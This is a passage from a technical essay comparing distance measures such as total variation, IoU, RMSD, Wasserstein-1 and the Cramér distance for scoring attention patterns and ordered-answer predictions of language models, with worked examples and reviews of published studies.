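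For attention, a concentrated error may be worse than the same total error spread over many weights. If the value vectors that a head averages vary independently around a common mean, small errors in many weights partly cancel, and the expected squared error in the head's output is proportional to $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$. This might help explain why squared error worked better than KL divergence when Li and colleagues chose which heads to freeze. Value vectors in a real text are unlikely to be fully independent, so the argument is only suggestive.

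A large attention sink further lowers the maximum possible RMSD. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that if two rows both put at least a share $s$ on the sink, their Euclidean distance is below $\sqrt{2}(1-s)$. With $s = 0.8$ and 100 tokens, RMSD stays below 0.03 however much the rows differ on the other tokens. The average sink share in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, is 0.84.

Switching to W1 does not solve the sink problem. One of their examples compares the attention row (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the sink first, to two others. The row (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) divides its non-sink attention in the same 4:1 ratio, and the row (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) reverses that ratio. The reversed row is nevertheless closer under both Euclidean distance (0.08 against 0.26) and W1 over positions (0.06 against 0.24). After dropping the sink and rescaling, the row with the matching ratio is at distance zero under both measures.

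### RMSD on logits

Some studies compare logits instead of probabilities. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so TV and W1 do not apply to them directly. RMSD does apply to logits, but it then measures something different from RMSD on probabilities.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the RMSD between the two sets is 3 on the logits and 0 on the probabilities. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) warns that the logits of several models can vary widely even when their predictions agree, and normalizes them before comparing. Subtracting each model's mean logit removes this constant shift.

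RMSD on logits gives every outcome equal weight, even those that are almost impossible. If logits of 10, 0 and 0 change to 10, 0 and −10, no probability changes by more than 0.0001, but the RMSD between the logits, after subtracting the means, is 4.7. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most are very unlikely at any given point in a text, so RMSD on logits mainly measures differences in the logits of tokens that the model would hardly ever produce.

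Researchers have long asked whether those differences matter in distillation, which trains a small model to copy a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) notes that very negative logits may be mostly noise, because training hardly constrains them, but may also carry useful knowledge. Settings that gave these logits less weight worked best when the small model was much too small for the job. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) trained small models directly on the squared error of the logits and found that matching logits generally gave better results on new data than matching labels.

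In interpretability, logits are useful because they show when a component pushes an answer down, even if the answer was already unlikely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that the probability of such an answer barely changes, since it is near zero before and after the push. The study reports both logits and probabilities.

Measuring an effect in probabilities rather than logits can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Under one way of corrupting the input, the ratio measuring how concentrated the effect was on the subject's last token was 4.33 for probabilities and 1.22 for logit differences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises computing several metrics and, where they disagree, trusting the difference between two logits the most. Adding the same constant to both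 logits does not change this difference.

### Intersection-over-Union is TV on another scale

The formula that links IoU to TV takes only a few lines to derive. Let $A$ and $\hat{A}$ be attention matrices with $T$ rows, each summing to one, and let $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ be the average TV between matching rows. For any two entries,

$$\min(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}|a-b|, \qquad \max(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}|a-b|$$

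Over the whole matrix, the terms $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$ add up to $T$, because each matrix has a total of $T$. The terms $\tfrac{1}{2}|a-b|$ add up to the TV of each row in turn, which is $T\cdot\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$. Dividing the sum of the minima by the sum of the maxima gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{T - T\cdot\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{T + T\cdot\overline{\mathrm{TV}}} = \frac{1-\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{1+\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

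Hayes and colleagues give an average IoU of 0.69 for the best programs on GPT-2, which corresponds to a TV of about 0.18. Their appendix gives 0.61, which would be a TV of 0.24. The conversion is exact for a single pair of matrices but only approximate for an average over many heads, because the relation between IoU and TV is nonlinear.

IoU is lower than many readers would expect for a given error. An IoU of 0.5 means a third of the attention, not half, is in the wrong place.

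IoU shares TV's limitations. Candidate A has an IoU of 0 and B has 0.82, and A's score would still be 0 if its peak were 80 tokens away instead of one. Moulton and Jiang (2018), in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, point out another limitation. Changing (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) gives an IoU of 0.67, and so does changing (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2). The second change moves all of one outcome's probability onto another that was impossible before, so its KL divergence is infinite, while that of the first is only 0.08. They consider this kind of overlap score a poor choice for comparing likelihoods.

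### The Cramér distance: squared differences that respect order

On a line, W1 adds up the absolute differences between two cumulative distributions. The Cramér distance adds up their squares:

$$C(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(P_k - Q_k)^2$$

Dividing the Cramér distance by $n-1$ and taking the square root gives the RMSD of the cumulative distributions, so the Cramér distance is related to RMSD roughly as W1 is to TV. Unlike RMSD, it depends on order. For the two predicted attention rows that tied on every measure in the opening example, it is 0.25 when the peak is one token early and 0.75 when it is three tokens early.

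The Cramér distance also respects order, but it can disagree with W1 about which candidate is worse. In the 100-position example, it is 1 for candidate A and 0.5 for B, so it ranks A as worse, as TV and RMSD do. Moving an amount $m$ of probability over a distance $d$ adds $m\times d$ to W1 but only $m^2\times d$ to the Cramér distance. B misplaces a tenth of the probability, which the Cramér distance weights as a hundredth, so B would have to move it 100 positions to tie with A. The Cramér distance is therefore a poor substitute for W1 when an experimenter cares about rare, distant errors.

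The main reason to prefer it comes from training. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, show that minimizing W1 against samples can lead to the wrong distribution. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time, and a model learns a probability $\theta$ for it from one observation at a time. W1 between the prediction and a single observation is $1-\theta$ if the event happened and $\theta$ if it did not. The average is

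$$0.3(1-\theta) + 0.7\,\theta = 0.3 + 0.4\,\theta$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, so the model learns that the event never happens. With squares, the average is $0.3(1-\theta)^2 + 0.7\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at the correct value, $\theta = 0.3$.

Bellemare and colleagues also trained networks to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Cramér distance gave a lower error than training on W1 estimated from samples, even when they measured the error by W1. They conclude that the Cramér distance is "strictly superior" for machine learning. Their argument applies to training on samples, and it is much weaker when an experiment compares two softmax outputs, because both distributions are known in full.

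For outcomes that do not lie on a line, they suggest the energy distance, which requires only the distances between outcomes. It is twice the average distance between a draw from $p$ and a draw from $q$, minus the average distance between two draws from $p$, minus the average distance between two draws from $q$. On a line, this equals twice the Cramér distance. For candidate B it is $2\times 5 - 0 - 9 = 1$, which is twice 0.5.

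The Cramér distance had already been used in training under another name. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, Yu and Samaras, 2016) uses the sum of squared differences between the cumulative distributions as a loss for ordered classes such as age groups. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it penalizes mistaking an adult for a baby no more than mistaking an adult for a teenager.

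Despite its name, this loss is the Cramér distance, not the square of W1. For candidate B, the loss is 0.5, the square of W1 is 25 and the square of Wasserstein-2 is 250. It is therefore worth checking the formula when a paper uses the term "squared earth mover's distance".

Hou and colleagues compared the loss with cross-entropy on two collections of face photographs, using several networks. Networks trained with the loss put more faces in exactly the right age group in five of seven comparisons, and more within one group of the right answer in six of seven. The share in exactly the right group rose most with a small network, from 53.0% to 57.0%, but fell from 60.9% to 59.2% with one large pretrained network.

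When one of the two distributions is a known correct answer, the Cramér distance is also the ranked probability score, which forecasters have used since 1969. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) gives an example with three ordered classes, the first of which is correct. Two predictions each put 0.25 on the first class, but one puts the remaining 0.75 on the second class and the other puts it on the third. The Brier score, which is the summed squared error of the probabilities, is the same for both, while the ranked probability score is twice as high for the second prediction. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) uses the ranked probability score to choose a set of plausible answers.

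*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked probability score for football results, disputing that nearness should earn credit just because outcomes have an order. It also notes that all proper scores (those that the true distribution optimizes on average) rank a perfect forecast first but often rank imperfect forecasts differently. Explanations of neural networks are nearly always imperfect, so the choice of measure can decide which explanation ranks higher.

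### Properties side by side

In the table, $n$ outcomes lie in a row, one unit apart. The fifth column gives the score when probability $m$ moves between two outcomes a distance $d$ apart, which shows how much a small but distant error counts.

| Measure | Range | Unit | Depends on nearness? | Score for moving $m$ over $d$ | Effect of adding empty outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0 to 1 | none | no | $m$ | none |
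| IoU (1 is a perfect match) | 0 to 1 | none | no | $(1-m)/(1+m)$ | none |
| RMSD on probabilities | 0 to $\sqrt{2/n}$ | none | no | $m\sqrt{2/n}$ | score falls |
| W1 | 0 to $n-1$ | that of the ground metric | yes | $m\,d$ | score unchanged, maximum rises |
| Cramér distance | 0 to $n-1$ | that of the ground metric | yes | $m^2 d$ | score unchanged, maximum rises |

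## Does it suit attention patterns?

The obvious ground metric for attention is the number of tokens between two positions. Whether it gives sensible scores depends on what the head does and how much of its attention goes to the sink.

### When one token off is a near miss

Many claims about attention heads are about where they attend, such as "this head attends to the previous token" or "this head attends to the start of the sentence". Such an explanation can be essentially right and still be off by a token, because words and tokens don't correspond one to one.

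*ViewLLM*, a 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives a program that can misplace attention weights by one token. The program predicts that each word attends to the words it is linked to grammatically. It takes its word numbers from a grammar parser and adds one to each, to allow for a special token at the start of the text, but the model's tokenizer splits some words into several tokens. After the first word that splits in two, the program puts every weight one position too early. TV treats those weights as completely misplaced, while W1 measures the error as one token.

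W1 only partly solves this problem. The program's rows shift along with its columns, so the row for one word holds the prediction for the next word. W1 compares each row only with its counterpart, so it can't correct for a prediction in the wrong row. This is harmless for a previous-token head, whose rows all follow the same rule, but not for a head that follows grammar.

Another program on the same page predicts attention to punctuation marks. Here, predicting attention to the word next to a comma should earn no credit for being close, since that word is not punctuation.

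### Attention sinks can dominate the score

Suppose a head at position 500 puts all its attention on the previous token. One prediction shifts all of that attention by one token, so its W1 is 1. Another prediction leaves 95% in the right place and moves 5% to the first token, 498 positions away. Its W1 is 0.05 × 498, or about 25. TV reverses the order, giving 1 for the first prediction and 0.05 for the second.

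The first token is usually the attention sink, so shifting a little attention to it is more like reducing the head's effect than having it draw information from a distant word. But if distance is measured in tokens, this shift counts as the longest possible move.

The size of the effect follows from the bound on means. Let two rows divide their non-sink attention in the same way, with an average position of $m$, but put different shares $s$ and $s'$ on a sink at position 1. All the movement is in one direction, so W1 equals the difference in mean position:

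$$W_1 = |s - s'|\,(m-1)$$

The same error in the sink share therefore produces a larger W1 when the head attends further from the start of the text. For a previous-token head in a text of 1,000 tokens, a constant error of 5 percentage points gives an average W1 of about 25. The last 100 rows contribute 19% of the total and the first 100 contribute 1%.

In the example, deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rows makes the second prediction perfect, while the first still has a W1 of 1.

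Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on the sink, 0.008 on position 99 and 0.002 on position 50, and the prediction swaps the last two weights. W1 is 0.3 tokens with the sink included and 29 tokens after removing the sink and rescaling. Multiplying each row's score by its original non-sink share reverses this, so rows with nearly all their attention on the sink count for little.

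The sink share is also worth reporting separately. Papamichalis and Ruane found that attention rows become much less spread out during training, and that the growth of the sink accounted for 30% of this change in a model with 70 million parameters and 95% in one with a billion. They also found that using the wrong component (sink share or content) to choose which heads to remove can raise perplexity more than a hundredfold. They recommend the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of ratios between weights and splits exactly into a sink term and a content term. Unlike W1, it does not depend on how close two positions are.

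Dropping the sink requires knowing which token it is. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed mask token at a chosen position in every text during training. The first token acted as the sink when the mask was more than about 16 tokens from the start, but not always when the mask was closer.

If the distance between tokens is capped at 10, moving 5% of the attention to the sink gives an earth mover's distance of 0.5, and the one-token shift still gives 1. Any cap below 20 ranks the shift as worse than this 5-point error, but ranking it as worse than a 20-point error would need a cap below 5. A low cap suits heads that attend to nearby tokens, but it hides the difference between missing by 10 tokens and missing by 400. It also rules out the running-total formula, because the optimal transport plan may no longer keep the probability in order.

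One variation sets the distance between the sink and every other token to a constant $c$. The distance between any two other tokens is the number of tokens separating them, capped at $2c$. Without the cap, a detour through the sink could be shorter than a direct move, which would violate the triangle inequality. This variation keeps the sink's share of attention in the score but prevents it from dominating.

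Normalizing W1 by the largest distance in the row, which is 499 at position 500, changes the two scores to 0.002 and 0.05. The second prediction still scores 25 times worse, so normalizing does not correct for the attention sink. It gives early and late rows a comparable range, but a one-token error then scores 0.5 at position 3 and 0.002 at position 500. For a claim about the previous token, those errors should count equally.

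### Value vectors as the ground metric

Attention weights matter to the rest of the model only through the vectors they average. This suggests a different ground metric, in which two tokens are close if the head would fetch nearly the same information from either. Let $v_i$ be the value vector of token $i$ after the head's output matrix, which converts it into what the head adds to the model's running state. The distance between two tokens is then the length of the difference between their vectors:

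$$d(i,j) = \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

The head's output under an attention row $p$ is $o(p) = \sum_i p_i v_i$. Take any transport plan $\pi$ from $p$ to $q$. Its rows sum to $p_i$ and its columns to $q_j$, so

$$o(p) - o(q) = \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}v_i - \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}v_j = \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, which gives

$$\lVert o(p) - o(q)\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert$$

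The right-hand side is the plan's total of mass times distance moved. The inequality holds for every plan, including the one that minimizes this total, so **the head's output changes by at most W1**. This bound is not guaranteed when the ground metric is the distance between token positions.

The two metrics can rank predictions in opposite orders. In "The dog chased the cat", where the correct token is the second "the", prediction A is "chased", one token away, and prediction B is the first "The", three tokens away. Counting tokens favours A. If the two articles have similar value vectors, the new metric favours B, because the head would retrieve almost the same information from either article.

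In the first layer of a model that uses position only in its queries and keys, two copies of the same token have identical value vectors, so the distance between them is zero. W1 can then be zero for two different attention rows, so it is no longer a true metric.

The bound can be loose, because errors can cancel in the output. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of −1, 0 and 1. Attending only to the middle token gives an output of 0, and so does splitting attention equally between the outer two, but W1 between these two attention rows is 1. For a question about the head's effect, the actual change in output is a better measure, and an experimenter who has the value vectors can compute it directly, without a transport plan. W1 is useful if the claim is about which information the head reads, because then two errors shouldn't cancel.

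#### What this does to the sink

Moving attention to or from the sink adds much less to the earth mover's distance when the distance between tokens is measured between their value vectors. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) cites earlier work showing that special tokens often receive high attention but have value vectors of almost zero length. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that the entries of the sink's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens' value vectors.

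*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the angles between value vectors in five models. For pairs of ordinary tokens, the median cosine was about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral, which is nearly a right angle, and about 0.4 in Gemma. Between the sink token and ordinary tokens, it was slightly negative in all five models.

As a rough estimate from these figures, if ordinary value vectors have length $r$ and a pairwise cosine of 0.1, the distance between two of them is $r\sqrt{2 - 0.2} \approx 1.34r$. The distance from any of them to a sink of zero length is $r$. In the example at position 500, moving 5% to the sink now gives a distance of $0.05r$, and shifting everything by one token gives $1.34r$. The distance for the shift is now about 27 times the distance for the move to the sink, whereas before it was 25 times smaller.

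However, the near misses have also disappeared. If most pairs of ordinary tokens are about equally far apart, W1 over value vectors is close to a constant multiple of TV, apart from the discount for the sink. Real value vectors differ in length, though, and some pairs, such as repeated words, are closer than the median. W1 should improve on TV mainly in texts where the head can choose between such close tokens.

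A simpler way to use value vectors is to keep positions as the ground metric and change the weights. Oh and Schuler multiplied each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector, then rescaled the row to sum to 1. If a sink has 84% of the attention but its vector is one-twentieth as long as the others', its share falls to 21%.

### W1 against total variation in practice

Two studies from before 2025 compared W1 over positions with TV on the same attention data, and they reached opposite results.

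Oh and Schuler tested whether shifts in a model's attention predict how long people take to read a word. For each word, they compared the attention rows in the top layer of GPT-2 Small with the rows for the previous word. They measured the shift in several ways, including the Manhattan distance, which is twice TV, and the earth mover's distance over positions, normalized by length. The earth mover's distance fits a theory that turning to more distant words takes more effort, while the Manhattan distance fits earlier experiments that found the amount of intervening text made no difference to processing speed.

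Oh and Schuler used two sets of reading data. One contains 770,102 reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace. The other has 195,507 observations from tracking the eye movements of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler fitted a statistical model that included word length, word frequency and surprisal (how improbable the word is under GPT-2), and checked whether adding each attention measure improved its predictions.

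Most of the measures improved the fit on both collections, regardless of how Oh and Schuler weighted the attention. The exception was the earth mover's distance, which gave no improvement on the stories with ordinary attention weights, and none on the editorials with weights that account for vector length and later processing in the layer. The Manhattan distance was the best measure of change. On held-out data from the stories, an increase of one standard deviation in it predicted 6.59 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. On the editorials, the figures were 1.05 and 3.81.

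The attention sink may explain part of this result, since small changes in its share would outweigh other movements under the earth mover's distance. It can't explain all of it, because the failure on the editorials occurred with weights that should shrink the sink. Oh and Schuler suggest that a better ground metric might help, such as one that places recent tokens closer together. They used the held-out data to test only the measures that did best on exploratory data, so the earth mover's distance was not included.

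W1 did better in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to detect translations that have little or nothing to do with the source sentence. In a translation model's cross-attention, each output word attends to the source tokens. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged this attention over the last layer's heads and all the output words to get one distribution over the source tokens for each translation.

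One study compared each translation's attention distribution with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averaged the four smallest distances. A high average meant the attention was unlike that of any of these good translations. The test set contained 3,415 translations from German to English, of which human annotators had marked 294 as hallucinations.

The score had an AUROC of 0.842 with W1 over positions and 0.818 with TV. The AUROC is the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random other translation, so 0.5 is chance. When the detector was set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, it wrongly flagged 48% of the other translations with W1 and 52% with TV. Both gaps are larger than the variation between random seeds.

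W1 suits this task better than TV because the reference distributions come from different sentences, so the seventh token of one has no particular connection to the seventh token of another. TV still compares the distributions position by position, while W1 depends on whether the attention falls in roughly the same region. The advantage is modest, though, as choosing W1 over TV raised the AUROC by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for restricting the references to translations of similar length.

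In some comparisons, the choice of measure makes little difference. In *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025) studied image models that take three neighbouring slices of a sample as the red, green and blue channels of one picture. The two outer slices should matter equally. They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the output and compared the distributions of these values between slices using W1, a Jensen–Shannon measure and the Bhattacharyya distance (a measure of overlap). All three measures showed similar trends.

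The effect was so large that almost any measure would have detected it. On images of brain tissue, W1 between the outer slices was 30.6 for a model pretrained on colour photographs, and 0.28 when all three channels started from the pretrained weights for green. The result also has little bearing on whether W1 over token positions agrees with other measures, because the ground metric was the difference between two pixels' strengths of influence, not the distance between their positions.

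### Distance from uniform attention

Researchers also use W1 to measure how concentrated a head's attention is, by comparing a row with the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same weight. Defining distance by token position works poorly here, because the score then depends on where the attention falls as well as on how concentrated it is.

Suppose positions run from 0 at the start of a long sentence to 1 at the end. The earth mover's distance from the uniform distribution is 0.25 if all the attention is on the middle token and 0.5 if it is all on the last token. Both rows are as concentrated as possible, and both have a total variation distance from uniform of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

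Guerreiro and colleagues avoided the problem. Their second detector, "Wass-to-Unif", measures the distance from uniform attention. Despite its name, it is TV, because its ground distance is constant. For translations completely detached from the source, it had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.882 for the detector based on W1. For translations that wrongly repeat phrases, it had 0.698 and the W1 detector had 0.878. A combination of the two reached 0.872 over all types. That was higher than every earlier detector that used only the translation model, but a separate model that compares sentence meanings reached 0.917.

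*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* extends this work to all six decoder layers of the same translation model. It uses W1 over positions for the distance from uniform, which it attributes to the earlier study. The average distance was 0.296 for hallucinations and 0.249 for correct translations, values that suggest a scale from 0 to 1 like the one above. The study interprets the difference as greater concentration. It could also come from attention shifting towards the ends of the sentence, since hallucinating models often fix on punctuation or on the marker that ends the text. (The method section treats low scores as the warning sign, contrary to these results.)

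For hallucinations with no support in the source, the AUROC was 0.584 in the first layer, at least 0.93 in each of the next four and 0.750 in the last. For the two subtler types, the AUROC never exceeded 0.672, and in the last layer it fell below chance, to 0.461 and 0.374.

The weak result in the last layer is surprising because TV from uniform had worked so well there. A likely reason is the order of averaging. In a good translation, attention moves through the source words in turn, so it is peaked at each step but fairly even when averaged over all steps. In a detached hallucination, it stays on the same few tokens throughout. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged over the steps before measuring the distance, which preserves this contrast. The newer study measured each step separately and then averaged the distances. The ground metric and the comparison groups also differ, so the averaging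 may not explain the whole gap.

Two other results fit this explanation. The best detector in the newer study, with an AUROC of 0.957, doesn't use W1 and only measures how often the most-attended token changes from step to step. W1 between successive steps, which measures how far attention moves along the source, averaged 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for correct translations. Token positions suit this second use well because it is meant to measure movement.

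The unsupervised method transferred poorly to summaries. On 1,116 summaries from a standard benchmark, it separated faithful from unfaithful ones with an average balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 50% for chance and 72.1% for a model trained for the task. The 57.4% is probably too high, because the cut-off was chosen on the same data. A summarizer can also attend to the right sentence and still misreport it, which no measure of distance between attention patterns will detect.

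### Programs that imitate attention heads

Of these studies, the program-synthesis study by Hayes and colleagues most closely addresses how well an explanation predicts a head's attention. They first record the head's attention matrices on randomly chosen texts. They then give a language model a summary of these matrices and ask it to write programs that reproduce the matrices. Finally, they rank the programs by how well each predicts the head's attention on new texts.

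The result is a library of fewer than 1,000 programs. For each head, the study reports the IoU of the best program in the library, measured on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories:

| Model | Average IoU, main text | Average IoU, appendix | Equivalent TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.18 or 0.24 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.15 or 0.20 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | – | 0.12 |

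The abstract's figure of "above 75%" matches the main text if every head counts equally, because the two Llama models have far more heads than GPT-2. The appendix is harder to reconcile with the main text, because it gives lower averages and reverses the order of the models, describing Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's as high-confidence matches. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, had the worst scores, with most of its heads poorly matched.

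Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by an average of 16% across the three models, and performance on question-answering tests held up. Replacing more heads made the answers worse. Hayes and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many heads with an IoU below 0.40. They suggest that the slight improvement in some models when only a few heads were replaced may resemble the effect of pruning, or removing unneeded heads.

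A program can get a good average IoU mostly by predicting the sink. A program that puts all its attention on the first token has an IoU of $s/(2-s)$ with a head whose average sink share is $s$. With Papamichalis and Ruane's average share of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B, this trivial program would have an IoU of 0.72, about what the best programs achieve. The shares on TinyStories may be different, but Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token and only occasionally do something else.

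W1 would have scored some programs very differently. Suppose a head at position 100 puts 0.84 of its attention on the sink and 0.16 on the previous token. The table compares four possible programs. For the last column, the sink's value vector has zero length, and the other tokens' value vectors have length 1 and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1.

| Program | IoU | W1 over positions | W1 without the sink | W1 over value vectors |
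|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the sink | 0.72 | 15.7 | undefined | 0.16 |
| Right shares, one token too early | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Right shares, 49 tokens too early | 0.72 | 7.8 | 49 | 0.21 |
| Right tokens, only 0.74 on the sink | 0.82 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.10 |

IoU doesn't distinguish between the first three programs. W1 over positions correctly identifies the near miss, but it also ranks the last program, which reads the right token, below one that reads a token 49 places too early. Removing the attention sink corrects that ranking but leaves the trivial program without a score, because its row has no weight left to rescale.

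Earlier stages of the project did not commit to W1 either. A 2025 abstract in *Amiri Hayes* (2025), MIT's profile of the lead author, mentions only "computing distance metrics". The code on the *ViewLLM* page combines several programs by linear regression, which minimizes the squared error between the matrices and so corresponds to RMSD.

W1 might be most useful while the language model is writing the programs. Hayes and colleagues want to refine programs over several rounds with stronger feedback. IoU gives no credit to a program that is always one token off, so the score gives no reason to keep it. W1 computed without the sink would show that the program needs only a small correction.

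Researchers could use perplexity to test whether W1 would also choose better replacements for the heads. They could select one set of programs by IoU and another by W1, substitute each set into the model and compare how much each worsens the model's predictions, as Li and colleagues did for squared error and KL divergence. The texts should go beyond short stories, because heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, according to a 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site.

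## Does it suit predictions over ordered answers?

When a model's possible answers are years, ages, prices or points on a rating scale, the question determines the ground metric. For example, the distance between 1945 and 1985 is 40 years, and W1 is also in years. Such answers are the clearest case for W1, because someone who asks for a year usually cares how many years off the answer is.

Suppose a model names the year of a politician's birth, with a probability of 0.9 on 1945 and 0.1 on 1944. One ablation moves the 0.9 to 1946, and another moves it to 1985:

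| | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1985 | TV from intact | W1 from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Ablation A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 years |
| Ablation B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 36 years |

RMSD, KL divergence and JSD also give A and B the same score, but only A leaves the model's prediction close to the politician's birth year. Dividing W1 by TV gives the average distance the misplaced probability moved, which is 1 year in A and 40 years in B.

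### Sizes and prices

In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) used W1 in an early test of whether a language model's internal representation of a noun carries information about the thing's length, mass or price. They took the true values from a collection of quantities that web pages mention alongside each noun, and sorted them into 12 buckets, one for each power of ten. The target is a distribution because a noun can cover very different things, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

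They trained linear probes, which are simple models that read a property off the representations, on four language encoders. Word2vec has one fixed vector per word, while ELMo and BERT take the sentence into account. NumBERT is a version of BERT that they trained on text with all numbers in scientific notation. They scored the probes by accuracy (whether the likeliest bucket was right), by the mean squared error of the bucket probabilities, and by the earth mover's distance. These are the results for lengths:

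| | Accuracy | Squared error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average over all objects | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.077 |
| word2vec | 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| ELMo | 0.43 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| NumBERT | 0.40 | 0.021 | 0.052 |

ELMo is best on accuracy and squared error, but NumBERT is best on the earth mover's distance despite ranking third on the other two. NumBERT predicts the exact power of ten slightly less often than ELMo, but the probability it misplaces is closer to where it should be. Word2vec beats the baseline on accuracy and squared error but does worse than the baseline on the earth mover's distance. For masses, ELMo again has the highest accuracy and NumBERT the lowest earth mover's distance. For prices, the two tie on the earth mover's distance.

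NumBERT's lead over ELMo is small. A probe that picks the wrong bucket 60% of the time can hardly be off by only 0.05 buckets on average, so the published distances are probably W1 divided by the number of buckets. If so, the lead is less than 0.04 of a power of ten. Zhang and colleagues considered the earth mover's distance the most robust of the three scores in principle, but recommended looking at all three.

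They also trained probes that predict a single value instead of a distribution. For lengths, these probes have an earth mover's distance of 0.072 with all four encoders, although their accuracy ranges from 0.12 to 0.24. Probes that choose different buckets seem unlikely to all have the same distance, so these figures deserve little weight.

### Survey answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls with the answers of the general public and of 60 demographic groups. Each model's answer distribution comes from the probabilities it gives the answer letters. The paper uses W1 because most of the options have an order. If everyone polled answers "A great deal", TV and KL divergence score a model that answers "A fair amount" no better than one that answers "Not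 at all".

They numbered the options from 1 to $N$, so W1 is at most $N-1$. The score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{W_1}{N-1}$$

which they averaged over all questions. On a four-point scale, the model that says "A fair amount" scores 0.67 and the one that says "Not at all" scores 0.

These scores overstate how closely the models match people, because a model that gives every option the same probability always scores at least 0.5. Its average distance from even the most extreme answer is half the scale. Compared with political moderates, the nine models scored between 0.705 and 0.822, which on a four-point scale would be an average error of 0.89 to 0.53 steps. Text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback that typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, had the lowest score. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was.

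*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that a raw distance means little without a baseline. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) provides one by splitting the human respondents in half. W1 between the halves was 0.05 on one questionnaire and 0.03 on another, while the language models averaged 0.19 and 0.07 across many settings.

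Later work has not settled on W1. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses total variation (TV), even for some of the same poll questions and for four-point ratings of how likely people were to read a book. GPT-4's next-token probabilities had an average TV of 0.550 from the human answers, worse than the 0.363 from giving every answer equal probability. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) applies JSD to rating scales.

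Other studies choose the measure by the type of question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses a normalized W1 for ordered answers and TV for unordered ones. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which reads voters' profiles from a model's internal activations, uses W1 for age and income and the Jensen–Shannon distance for gender and education, although education levels are ordered and so could arguably use W1 too. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both distances and their average, which has no clear unit.

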